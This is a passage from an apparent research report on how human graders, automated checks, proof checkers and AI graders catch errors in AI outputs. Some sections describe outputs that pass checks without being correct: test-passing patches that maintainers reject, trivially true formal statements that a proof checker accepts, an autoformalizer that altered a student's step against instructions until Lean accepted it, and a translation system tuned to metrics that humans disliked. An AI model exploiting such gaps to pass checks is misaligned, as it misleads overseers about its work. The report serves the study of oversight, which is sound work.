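GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is better evidence of a knowledge limit in people. David Rein and colleagues built it mainly for experiments on how people can supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. Other experts in the same field and skilled people from other fields then attempted them.

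The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that they got only 34% right, while people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%. Random guessing would give 25%. If people guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

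Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap, because the non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and were accomplished people who knew how to research a question. GPQA didn't give the same people different amounts of time, so it can't rule out that a full day per question would have helped. Most grading budgets couldn't cover that much time anyway.

The result probably understates what non-experts can do on ordinary material, because the writers were trying to stump them. Answering a question is also a different task from grading. A grader sees a proposed answer and perhaps its reasoning, which can make checking easier, but nobody tells the grader which sentence to question.

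The experts agreed with the question writers 65% of the time, but in about a quarter of the disagreements they later acknowledged a clear mistake of their own. Not counting those mistakes against the questions raises agreement to 74%. The remaining 26% could be faulty questions or mistakes the experts didn't recognise.

These percentages cover all the questions the team collected. The main benchmark keeps 448 questions, and the stricter GPQA Diamond keeps 198 on which the experts supported the answer and most non-experts failed. Non-experts' accuracy on Diamond would be misleading, because the team chose those questions partly by whether non-experts got them wrong.

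Diamond's answer key probably contains some mistakes too. The benchmark directory labindex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions (some 16 of the 198) may be invalid. Errors in the key are unlikely to have created the gap between experts and non-experts, because they penalise people who know the right answer and so would tend to lower the experts' scores.

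Most people also lack the knowledge to check the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical analysis of weaker and stronger models' answers to find questions whose keys may be wrong. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it covered. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible option that the key marked wrong. This could mean that the key was wrong or that the stronger models had fallen for an option designed to mislead. The researchers treated every GPQA key as correct in their main analysis because non-experts couldn't reliably judge the questions.

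Models have since outscored both groups of people. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 96.3%. GPQA still shows that, for people, half an hour with a search engine is often a poor substitute for training in the field.

### Asking graders to look again

A pilot takes planning, but one can also learn why graders missed an error from their past work. The simplest method is to have someone review that work.

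Lawyers have studied this question because they often have to search huge collections of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, first used a game to show that people can disagree even when there is a right answer. This matters because some people had concluded from reviewers' frequent disagreement that relevance was a matter of opinion. In the game, eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 letter Ts and picked those that were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. They produced nine different combinations, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled every case.

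Grossman and Cormack then examined a 2009 exercise in which law students and contract lawyers had coded 49,285 documents for seven mock requests. Teams competing in the exercise appealed 2,976 of the decisions, and senior lawyers reversed 2,652 of those. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the reversed decisions, using the original requests and written guidelines. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, with about 5% open to argument. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline.

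A reader without legal training could have spotted some of the original mistakes. One reviewer had marked an email about baseball as relevant to a request about football. Another had apparently taken "rip it to shreds" as a reference to destroying documents. Grossman and Cormack attribute the vast majority of the disagreements to simple human error that careful rereading can identify.

This is good evidence that the disagreements weren't all matters of opinion, but weaker evidence that the errors were effort-limited for the original reviewers. The people who reread the documents were experts in this kind of review, and what was clear to them might not have been clear to a law student. The subject of the request may have mattered too. Senior lawyers reversed 60% of the decisions that a document was relevant to "prepay transactions", a type of commodity deal, but less than 3% of those for football.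 Technical subjects didn't always have high reversal rates, though. The rate for an accounting rule called FAS 140 was under 7%.

Asking the original grader again is a more direct test. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests, and later reconsidered ten documents from it without seeing the earlier decisions. Five of the new decisions matched the old ones, three were the opposite, and Grossman called the other two arguable. These were the ten documents in the sample on which Cormack had disagreed or seen room for argument, so the 50% match rate doesn't measure Grossman's usual consistency, but it does show that a specialist's first answer on a hard case can change without any new knowledge.

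A project could do the same with its own graders, in stages. It first returns a set of graded passages, including some without errors, and asks the grader to reread them without saying which ones contain errors. Any errors the grader now catches were missed for lack of effort. For the rest, the project points to the exact sentence and, if that fails, supplies the relevant fact. A grader who recognises the error only after learning that kidney disease changes the dose lacked that knowledge. If the fact doesn't help, the grader may not understand how it applies, or may have a reasonable objection to the answer key.

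### Watching where graders look

Radiology researchers can sometimes tell why someone missed an abnormality by tracking the person's eyes. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine developed the method with chest X-rays that contained small lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes the three kinds of misses they distinguished. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, the radiologist looked at or near it for less than 600 milliseconds, apparently without picking it out from the background. In a decision error, the radiologist looked longer but still didn't report it.

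About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. More time and a more systematic search should help most with the search errors. Decision errors are more likely to involve a lack of knowledge, because the radiologist seems to have seen the nodule and judged it harmless. But these error types only roughly separate a lack of effort from a lack of knowledge, because radiologists also use knowledge to decide where to look, and even a trained radiologist can misjudge an ambiguous nodule.

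The 600-millisecond limit is debatable too. As *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so a single limit may put some misses in the wrong group. The mix of errors also varies with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a relatively small share of misses in a study of lung cancer screening with CT scans, and that search errors almost disappeared in a virtual fly-through of the colon. A project therefore can't assume that the 30–25–45 split applies to its own graders.

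Gaze data can also help people correct their misses. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* describes research in which readers' performance improved by 16% when they saw an image again with feedback based on where their gaze had lingered. The feedback showed them where to look again but contained no information about lung cancer, so they must have been able to correct some of their misses without new medical knowledge. Part of the gain may have come from the second look itself.

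The behavior of people grading text is easier to record. A project can log how long a paragraph stayed on the screen, which links the grader opened and what they searched for. If a grader scrolled past a table in two seconds and missed a wrong total in it, that was probably a search error. A grader who spent a minute on the sentence about Zostavax and searched for nothing probably didn't know the vaccine was outdated. This method doesn't work for omissions, such as a missing dose reduction, because there is nothing on the page to look at. For those, the project has to ask the grader what a complete answer would contain.

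## Which errors can software remove before people grade?

Software can catch an error if someone has written a rule that the error breaks and the program can find the text the rule applies to. In the shingles answer, a program could detect the wrong number of tablets (48 instead of 42), the conflicting course lengths and the non-existent article. A careful person with web access could too, but software applies the same checks to every answer, even across thousands of them.

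The outdated vaccine and the missing dose reduction are harder for software to catch. If a pharmacist has compiled a list of withdrawn products and a table of maximum doses by kidney function, a program can check the answer against both. Hospital prescribing systems contain rules like these. A specialist still has to supply the knowledge once and keep it current, but doesn't have to apply it to each answer.

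### Sums, units and format

To check a calculation, a program needs the numbers, their units and the operation that connects them. These are easy to find in an invoice with labelled fields. In ordinary prose, the program first has to identify that "48 tablets" should be the product of three other numbers, and otherwise it will miss any error. A unit check converts quantities to a common unit, so that 1,000 mg matches 1 g but not 1,000 micrograms. Format and consistency rules can require that a report has all its sections, that every date is a real calendar date, and that the patient's age is the same throughout.

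A wrong number passes all of these checks if the answer uses it consistently. Two 500 mg tablets three times a day do add up to 3,000 mg, so the excessive dose in the shingles answer would pass.

Software also can't always determine how to correct an error it finds. Forty-eight tablets would be the right number for an eight-day course, so either the number of tablets or the number of days could be wrong. Flagging the conflict is safer than silently changing 48 to 42, which might hide a wrong course length.

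### Reported statistics

A similar check works for the statistics in research papers, and researchers have measured its accuracy. A standard test result contains a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. A program can recompute the p-value from the other two numbers.

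*statcheck* (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020) describes a free program that checks reported p-values. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. For example, it accepts "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04" but flags "t(28) = 1.80, p = .04", because the second p-value should be about .08. It labels this a "gross inconsistency" because the error moves the result across the usual .05 threshold for significance.

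Some tests look for an effect in only one direction, which halves the p-value, so .04 would be correct for a test of that kind. The program can allow for this by accepting such a result if a word like "one-tailed" appears anywhere in the article. It can therefore miss a real error if the author used the word about a different test.

*The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) reports that statcheck detects between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies among the results it reads, depending on the settings. Its false-alarm rate is between 0% and 4%. When errors are rare, even a 4% rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If 100 of 1,000 results are inconsistent, then at the worst figure for each rate, statcheck flags 85 of them along with 36 consistent results, so about 30% of its flags are wrong.

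Many false alarms come from legitimate corrections. Researchers who run several tests often multiply each p-value by the number of tests, so the corrected value no longer matches the test statistic. False alarms can cause resentment. The publisher PsychOpen says some authors felt denounced when automatic statcheck reports on their papers appeared on a public discussion site, especially because some of the alleged errors were not errors.

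Statcheck's larger weakness is that it can't read many results. One comparison used 1,148 results that people had extracted by hand from psychology articles. Counts in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* imply that statcheck read 712 of them, or 62%. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* puts the share at 67.5%, apparently because it also counts 63 results that only the software found. Most of the unread results were in tables or had an extra number in the middle of the standard format. If errors are equally common in the results statcheck can't read, it detects only 53% to 62% of all inconsistencies.

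The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs only a mean, the number of people, and the fact that every answer was a whole number. Suppose a report gives a mean rating of 3.47 from 20 people who each chose a whole number from 1 to 5. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 = 69.4. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can have a mean of 3.47.

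The test works best on small samples. With *N* ratings, where *N* is below 100, the mean can end in only *N* of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits. If a mistake produced random decimals, the test would miss it about 20% of the time with 20 ratings and 90% of the time with 90. With 100 or more ratings, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect any mistakes.

An impossible mean can also have an innocent explanation. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 could have given a total of 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. If each person's score is the average of three questions, there are 60 whole-number answers, and 208/60 also rounds to 3.47. Rounding can cause false alarms too, so *Statistical heartburn*, which used the test on four papers about pizza from a Cornell laboratory, accepted both 0.12 and 0.13 for a mean of 0.125.

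*The GRIM Test* applied the method to 260 psychology articles. Only 71 had suitable data, and 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that such anomalies alone don't prove misconduct. They also don't always change the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review that pooled animal studies, found possible inconsistencies in seven of the 11 studies it could test, but leaving out all seven barely changed the pooled result.

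People wrote most or all of the papers behind these rates, and AI-written reports may have different errors and formats. Invented ratings that are averaged correctly will pass both tests, whether a person or an AI wrote the report.

### Citations

Checking a citation involves three questions, and each needs a different kind of grader. Suppose the shingles answer had cited a real article on valaciclovir.

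| Question | Who can answer it | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Software | The title, authors and year match a database record |
| Does it support the claim as stated? | A careful reader | The article does recommend 1,000 mg three times a day |
| Is it the right authority for this case? | A specialist | The trial excluded people with kidney disease |

To check whether a cited source exists, a program can search a library catalogue or a database of journal articles for a record that matches the title, authors, year and any identifier. It can flag an invented article, or an identifier that leads to a different one. It may also wrongly flag a real source if the database doesn't cover it, as can happen with old books, court filings and government reports, or if the answer misspells the title.

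A real but irrelevant article passes this check. So if a company trains a model only to avoid invented references, the model could learn to cite real articles that don't support its claims.

Someone has to open the article and find the relevant passage to check whether it supports the claim. An ordinary grader can often do this, for example by noticing that the article recommends a drug for adults while the answer recommends it for children. It can be slow, especially if the answer cites a long report without a page number. An AI grader can try too, but it has to judge what the passage means instead of applying a fixed rule.

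Judging whether a source is the right authority takes knowledge of the field. A lawyer might recognise that a court decision comes from the wrong jurisdiction, and a doctor might know that a newer guideline has replaced the cited one. Software can do part of this work when somebody keeps a suitable list. Crone and Green report that the Retraction Watch database contained more than 47,000 retracted papers in April 2024, and that researchers often keep citing papers after they are retracted. A program can check every reference against such a list, but there is no similar list of trials that don't apply to a 72-year-old with failing kidneys.

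### Running code against tests

Programmers write tests that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, uses such tests to grade AI-written patches. Epoch AI explains that each patch has to pass two sets of tests. The first set should fail before the patch is applied and pass afterward, which shows that the patch solved the problem. The second should pass both before and after, which shows that the patch didn't break anything those tests cover.

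Passing the tests doesn't show how the code behaves on inputs that no test covers, or whether other programmers can read and maintain it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much this matters. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from three of the benchmark's projects. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They didn't know who had written which patch.

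The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. Even after METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style or failure to follow the project's standards. Others were because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

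Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can fail a patch that solves the same problem differently. METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem (3.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be several times higher.

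An earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives more detail about what tests miss. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. Of the four that had passed, one still got the core function wrong, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of these four, about a third of the time the original programmers took to write such a patch from scratch.

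Three of the four patches that passed had problems with formatting, style rules or data types, which programs called linters and type checkers often detect. Judging whether the code suits the project takes more knowledge. A skilled programmer new to the project may not know its conventions, so some of these faults are knowledge-limited even for professionals.

The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so maintainers may accept patches from current models more often. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

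### Formal proofs and what they prove

A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq offers a much stronger guarantee than a set of tests. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. An invalid proof is extremely unlikely to get through, because the part of the checker that has to be right is small and people have verified it.

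Proof-checking software can save people a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Nobody has to read the Lean proof to know that it is valid, because Lean checks it, but someone still has to confirm that the final formal statement is Fermat's Last Theorem.

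That is easy for such a short and famous statement but can be hard for others. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

- The correct version requires that the set isn't empty, and states that some point *x* has a value at least as high as every other point *y*.
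- Another version omits the requirement that the set isn't empty. It is false, so any attempt to prove it should fail and reveal the mistake.
- The last version states that for every *y* there is some *x* whose value is at least as high. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y* itself.

A checker will accept a proof of the trivial version as readily as a proof of the real theorem. The two versions differ only in the order of two phrases, so a reader without training in logic could easily miss the difference.

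Translation into a formal language goes wrong fairly often. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells formal verification, cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well-formed, but only 60.5% of all the translations were faithful to the original, so about a third of the accepted ones had the wrong meaning.

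For grading, the worst mistranslations hide an error. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), which tested eight translation systems. The input was a deliberately wrong step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). One system translated the step but restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the premise became impossible, and the wrong step became provable because in logic anything follows from an impossible premise. All four systems specially trained for translation often made wrong steps provable like this, while general-purpose models did this much less often.

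*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In one common pattern, a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean rejected the translated step, so the system kept revising it until Lean accepted it. This corrected the student's mistake, even though the system had been instructed to preserve such mistakes.

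*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) links each phrase of the original to its counterpart in the formal translation and labels each link separately, so a grader can look for one missing condition at a time. The grader also needs the surrounding text, because mathematicians often rely on conventions they stated pages earlier or not at all.

Readers of proofs about software also need to check exactly what was proved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are particular ways of running the code. They show that for any input under 64 MB,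 the program will exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

This is far stronger than ordinary testing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But the property is narrow. An image library could show the wrong picture every time and still satisfy it, as long as it didn't crash or fail one of its own checks. Other proofs cover much more. Researchers proved that about 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 operating system kernel do exactly what the specification requires, but Tolmach and Klaus note that experts first spent years on that specification.

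### How cleaning affects later graders

If software removes the slips before people grade, the graders can spend their time on other errors. Suppose a specialist takes ten minutes to grade each answer and spends three of them checking sums and references. Software that did this checking would save 50 hours over 1,000 answers, or $4,500 at $90 an hour. Removing the slips first might also improve the grading, if obvious mistakes distract graders from subtle ones, as may have happened in *JuICE*.

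On the other hand, a visible slip can be a sign of a more serious problem. Nuijten and Polanin note that inconsistent statistics can be a symptom of sloppiness or questionable research practices, and that many flagged inconsistencies in one paper may reflect its overall statistical quality. A specialist who sees a wrong sum in a medical answer might read the rest more carefully.

Visible slips are a useful warning of deeper faults only if the two tend to occur together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a serious hidden fault, and that half of these also contain a visible slip, compared with a fifth of the other 900. An answer with a slip then has a 22% chance of a hidden fault (50 of 230), and an answer without one has a 6% chance (50 of 770). If software silently corrects every slip, graders can no longer tell these groups apart and know only that 10% of all the answers have a hidden fault.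 If slips are equally common in answers with and without hidden faults, correcting them removes no information about which answers have those faults.

A little evidence suggests that formatting and similar problems may be only weakly linked to deeper failures in AI-written code. In METR's 2025 comparison, these problems appeared in 73% of the patches that failed the tests and 75% of those that passed. But the comparison included only 15 patches, and the link could be stronger in medical or legal text.

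Graders may also be more lenient when they know that an output has passed a check. In its 2026 study, METR told maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, and the maintainers still rejected many of them. But no comparison group reviewed the same patches without this information, so the study can't show whether knowing the test results made the maintainers more lenient. METR also didn't compare cleaned patches with uncleaned ones.

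It is unclear whether anyone has directly tested how cleaning affects grading. Researchers could plant the same serious errors in three versions of each answer: one with its slips intact, one that software has silently corrected, and one that software has corrected with a note of every change. Each grader would see only one version of each answer. If graders found more of the serious errors in the silently corrected version than in the original, the time and attention saved would outweigh the loss of the warnings that slips provide. The version with notes would show whether graders can have both benefits, since it removes the slips but still tells graders where they were.

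## What do more graders fix, and what do they leave?

A project can have several people grade each output and combine their findings. This works well for errors that any of the graders could have caught, but helps much less with errors that hardly any of them could recognise.

### One flag or a majority

Suppose ordinary graders spend five minutes each on an output. In the earlier example, one such grader finds an effort-limited error 57% of the time and a knowledge-limited error 3% of the time. Now let three of them check the same output independently. The project could escalate a passage, meaning send it on for a closer look, whenever anyone flags it. An error then gets through only if all three graders miss it. If each finds it with probability *p*, the group finds it with probability

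1 − (1 − *p*)³.

Alternatively, the project could act only when at least two of the three agree. The probability is then

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The table also includes correct passages, on the assumption that each grader wrongly flags 3% of them.

| Passages flagged | One grader | Any of three | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort-limited errors | 57% | 92% | 60% |
| Knowledge-limited errors | 3% | 9% | 0.3% |
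| Correct passages | 3% | 9% | 0.3% |

A majority vote barely helps with effort-limited errors, because each grader finds them only slightly more than half the time. Even nine graders would find 67% of them by majority. For knowledge-limited errors, a majority vote is worse than a single grader. If only one of three graders knows that doctors no longer use Zostavax, the two who saw nothing wrong outvote that grader.

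Acting on single flags keeps that person's contribution, but the project still has to happen to have recruited such a person. If 5% of the pool has the relevant knowledge, a group of three includes at least one person who has it only 14% of the time, so three graders can't catch the error more often than that, however long they look. It would take 14 graders to have an even chance of including one.

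Escalating every passage that any grader flags also escalates every false alarm. Suppose 1,000 passages contain 80 effort-limited errors and 20 knowledge-limited ones. With three graders, this rule would escalate about 154 passages: 74 with effort-limited errors, 2 with knowledge-limited errors and 79 with no error (the numbers are rounded). A majority vote would escalate about 51, of which only 2 or 3 would have no error.

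In this example, graders flag knowledge-limited errors no more often than correct passages, so a flag without a reason is not evidence of a knowledge-limited error. A flag from a single grader is therefore most useful when graders must give a reason that someone else can check, such as "this vaccine has left the market".

### When graders miss the same errors

These calculations assume that graders miss errors independently, which is often false. Suppose 60% of errors are of kinds that each grader catches 95% of the time, and the other 40% are of kinds that no grader catches. One grader still finds 57% of all errors on average. But three graders who escalate on any flag find only 60%, not the 92% they would find if their misses were independent.

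Graders can make the same mistakes because they lack the same knowledge or share the same habits. Those who trained in the same country may all be unaware of a rule that applies elsewhere. If three graders skip tables, a fourth will probably skip them too. Habits can also make graders flag the same correct passage, and if most of them do, a majority vote will mark it wrong.

A project with planted errors can test for this by multiplying the graders' miss rates and comparing the result with the share of errors they all missed. In the invented medical report near the start, A missed 8 of the 10 errors and B missed 7. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 56% of the errors (0.8 × 0.7), but both missed the same 7 (70%). With ten errors the difference could easily be chance, but with several hundred it would be good evidence that adding similar graders will help less than the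 formula predicts.

### Crowds and professional translators in 2021

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses human ratings to rank translation systems. In 2020, crowd workers rated the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators rated the English-to-German ones. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators regrade the same material. The translators graded ten translations of each of 1,418 English segments and 2,000 Chinese segments. Two or three of the ten were by people and the rest by machines.

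Six professionals worked on each language pair, with three grading each segment. They could see the whole document. They highlighted up to five errors per segment and labelled each by type and severity. A major error normally added five points to the score and a minor error added one, so a lower score is better. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors.

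The published rankings show how often each group ranked a pair of translation systems in the same order as the professionals' error marks did. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT ratings | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Other professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

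Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between the official ratings and the error marks for German, and a negative one for Chinese. The other professionals used a simple rating and ranked the systems in almost the same order as the error marks. The choice of graders therefore seems to have mattered more than the marking method for ranking whole systems. The two professional methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

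The ratings of human translations changed the most. The one human translation in the official Chinese-to-English ranking came last of nine, but the professionals ranked it ahead of every machine. Human translations into German averaged 0.83 error points per segment by the professionals' marks, and machine translations averaged 2.41. For Chinese to English, the averages were 3.53 and 5.33. The crowd workers saw almost no gap in Chinese to English, giving the best machine 5.11 out of 6 and the two human translations 5.09 and 5.03.

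Crowd workers may share a preference for literal translations, which are easier to rate. Freitag and colleagues suggest this to explain the rankings of one German translation, which linguists had reworded as freely as they could while keeping the meaning. It came last of ten in the official ranking and fifth with the crowd workers, but both groups of professionals put it third, behind only the other two human translations. Adding crowd workers with the same preference would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

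More ratings reduce random variation. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking translation systems reliably takes 951 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. They counted a ranking as reliable if its expected rank correlation with the full data was at least 0.9.

The crowd and professional ratings aren't fully comparable. Each segment got three ratings from professionals but only one from crowd workers. The official raters for Chinese to English also compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original, which may have penalised good translations that used different words. The machine systems all date from 2020, so the measured gap between human and machine translation is out of date.

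### How translation evaluation stands now

WMT later gave priority to professional translators, partly because crowd workers were worse at detecting subtle errors, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). With the new graders and much better systems, human translations no longer reliably rank at the top. They were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*) and for 6 of 15 in 2025 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

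The 2025 graders included professional translators, linguists, students and a paid "expert crowd". For most languages, each segment normally received two annotations, but graders often worked quickly, averaging from 23 seconds per segment for English to Ukrainian to 101 seconds for English to Italian. A researcher who rechecked some of the Serbian translations found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some graders had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. A quick second reading may not fix problems like these.

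Training a model on a pool's approval can leave in place the errors that its graders cannot detect. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system in the 2025 competition, was trained on scores from automatic graders. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all but one language pair, but human graders usually preferred other systems.

WMT (2026) adopted a contrastive method, in which graders see several translations of the same text side by side. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the resulting dataset. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had already tested the method with professional English-to-Japanese translators. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two graders' scores from 20 to 17 points out of 100. But the graders also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per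 segment instead of 1.9, so the better agreement doesn't establish that they caught more of the real errors.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026) measures more directly what different graders catch. The researchers collected marks on 600 English-to-Russian translations from experts, who were professional translators, and from "assessors", who earned about half as much per hour. The assessors were native Russian speakers with advanced English but weren't required to have training in translation. The researchers also used the marks from WMT's own annotators. They took two experts' marks as the reference and measured how many of those marks each of the other graders found.

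| Graders | Typical time per segment | All errors found | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 14 minutes | 47% | 65% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 5 minutes | 39% | 56% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 5 minutes | 32% | 50% |
| WMT annotators | About 68 seconds | 12% | 27% |

These groups differ in pay, training and time, so the table can't show how much of the experts' lead came from knowledge. Giving some assessors 14 minutes would help answer that. The side-by-side view raised the assessors' detection rate by more than 7 percentage points without any training, so they must have been able to recognise some of the errors they missed when they saw one translation at a time.

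The experts also missed more than half of each other's marks. Some of the missed marks were probably matters of taste, since more than half of all marks concerned fluency. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found similar disagreement in older WMT data. Even when they counted any overlap between two people's marks as a match, the F1 score was only 0.51. It was lower for minor errors than for major ones.

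If two assessors' misses were independent, together they would find about 63% of the errors an expert marks, which is more than another expert finds alone. That makes pairs of assessors worth testing, but it doesn't show that they can replace an expert, because two people without training in translation could easily miss the same errors.

*Beyond Prompts* tested combinations of AI graders. One model found 51.5% of the errors. Merging three runs of one model raised this to 57.0%, and merging reports from three different models raised it to 60.3%, probably because different models miss fewer of the same errors than repeated runs of one model do. Adding two more models raised detection only to 62.6%, while the share of flags that matched an expert's mark fell from 45.8% to 42.1%.

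How the reports were merged mattered more than how many there were. When Claude Opus 4.6 merged the three models' reports, detection was 60.3%. When GPT-5.4 merged reports from the same models, it was 48.0%, lower than for the single model. A merging step can discard a correct finding from one grader, much as a majority vote does.

AI graders may share habits too. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI grader that ranked human-corrected machine translations highest, averaging 1.3, and translations people had written from scratch much lower, at 13.3. The corrected versions may have been better, but the grader may also have preferred text that stays close to the original, as the crowd workers apparently did in 2021.

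### Where several non-experts match an expert

The best-known evidence in favour of crowds is *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), by Rion Snow, Brendan O'Connor, Daniel Jurafsky and Andrew Ng. They paid non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The workers judged the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of words, whether one sentence follows from another, the order of events in a text, and the meaning of a word in context. Their combined labels agreed well with the experts' labels. For emotions, it took an average of about four non-experts to match one expert.

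All five tasks use short texts and knowledge that most fluent speakers have. Someone can misread a headline or click the wrong button, but different people usually make these mistakes on different items, so averaging their answers works well. If each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

A more recent result also favours non-experts, though it concerns individuals, not groups. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026) compared three kinds of annotator on English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. WMT's own annotators had taken a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors. In-house evaluators, who had good English but were not required to have translation experience, used nearly the same method, took about two and a half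 minutes and marked 3.34. Professional translators used a more detailed method, took over six minutes and marked 4.66.

The in-house evaluators marked almost as many major errors as the professionals, 1.68 per segment against 1.74. They also told the systems apart nearly as well. Overall scores from their annotations separated the eight translation systems into six groups, compared with seven for the professionals' annotations and two for WMT's.

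This result fits the pattern in Snow and colleagues' tasks, because fluent speakers of both languages can recognise many bad translations if they take the time. But the two groups may have found different errors even though their counts were equal. *Beyond Prompts* matched individual marks and found that similar non-experts caught 50% to 56% of the severe errors, while experts caught 65%.

### Do non-experts become less useful as outputs improve?

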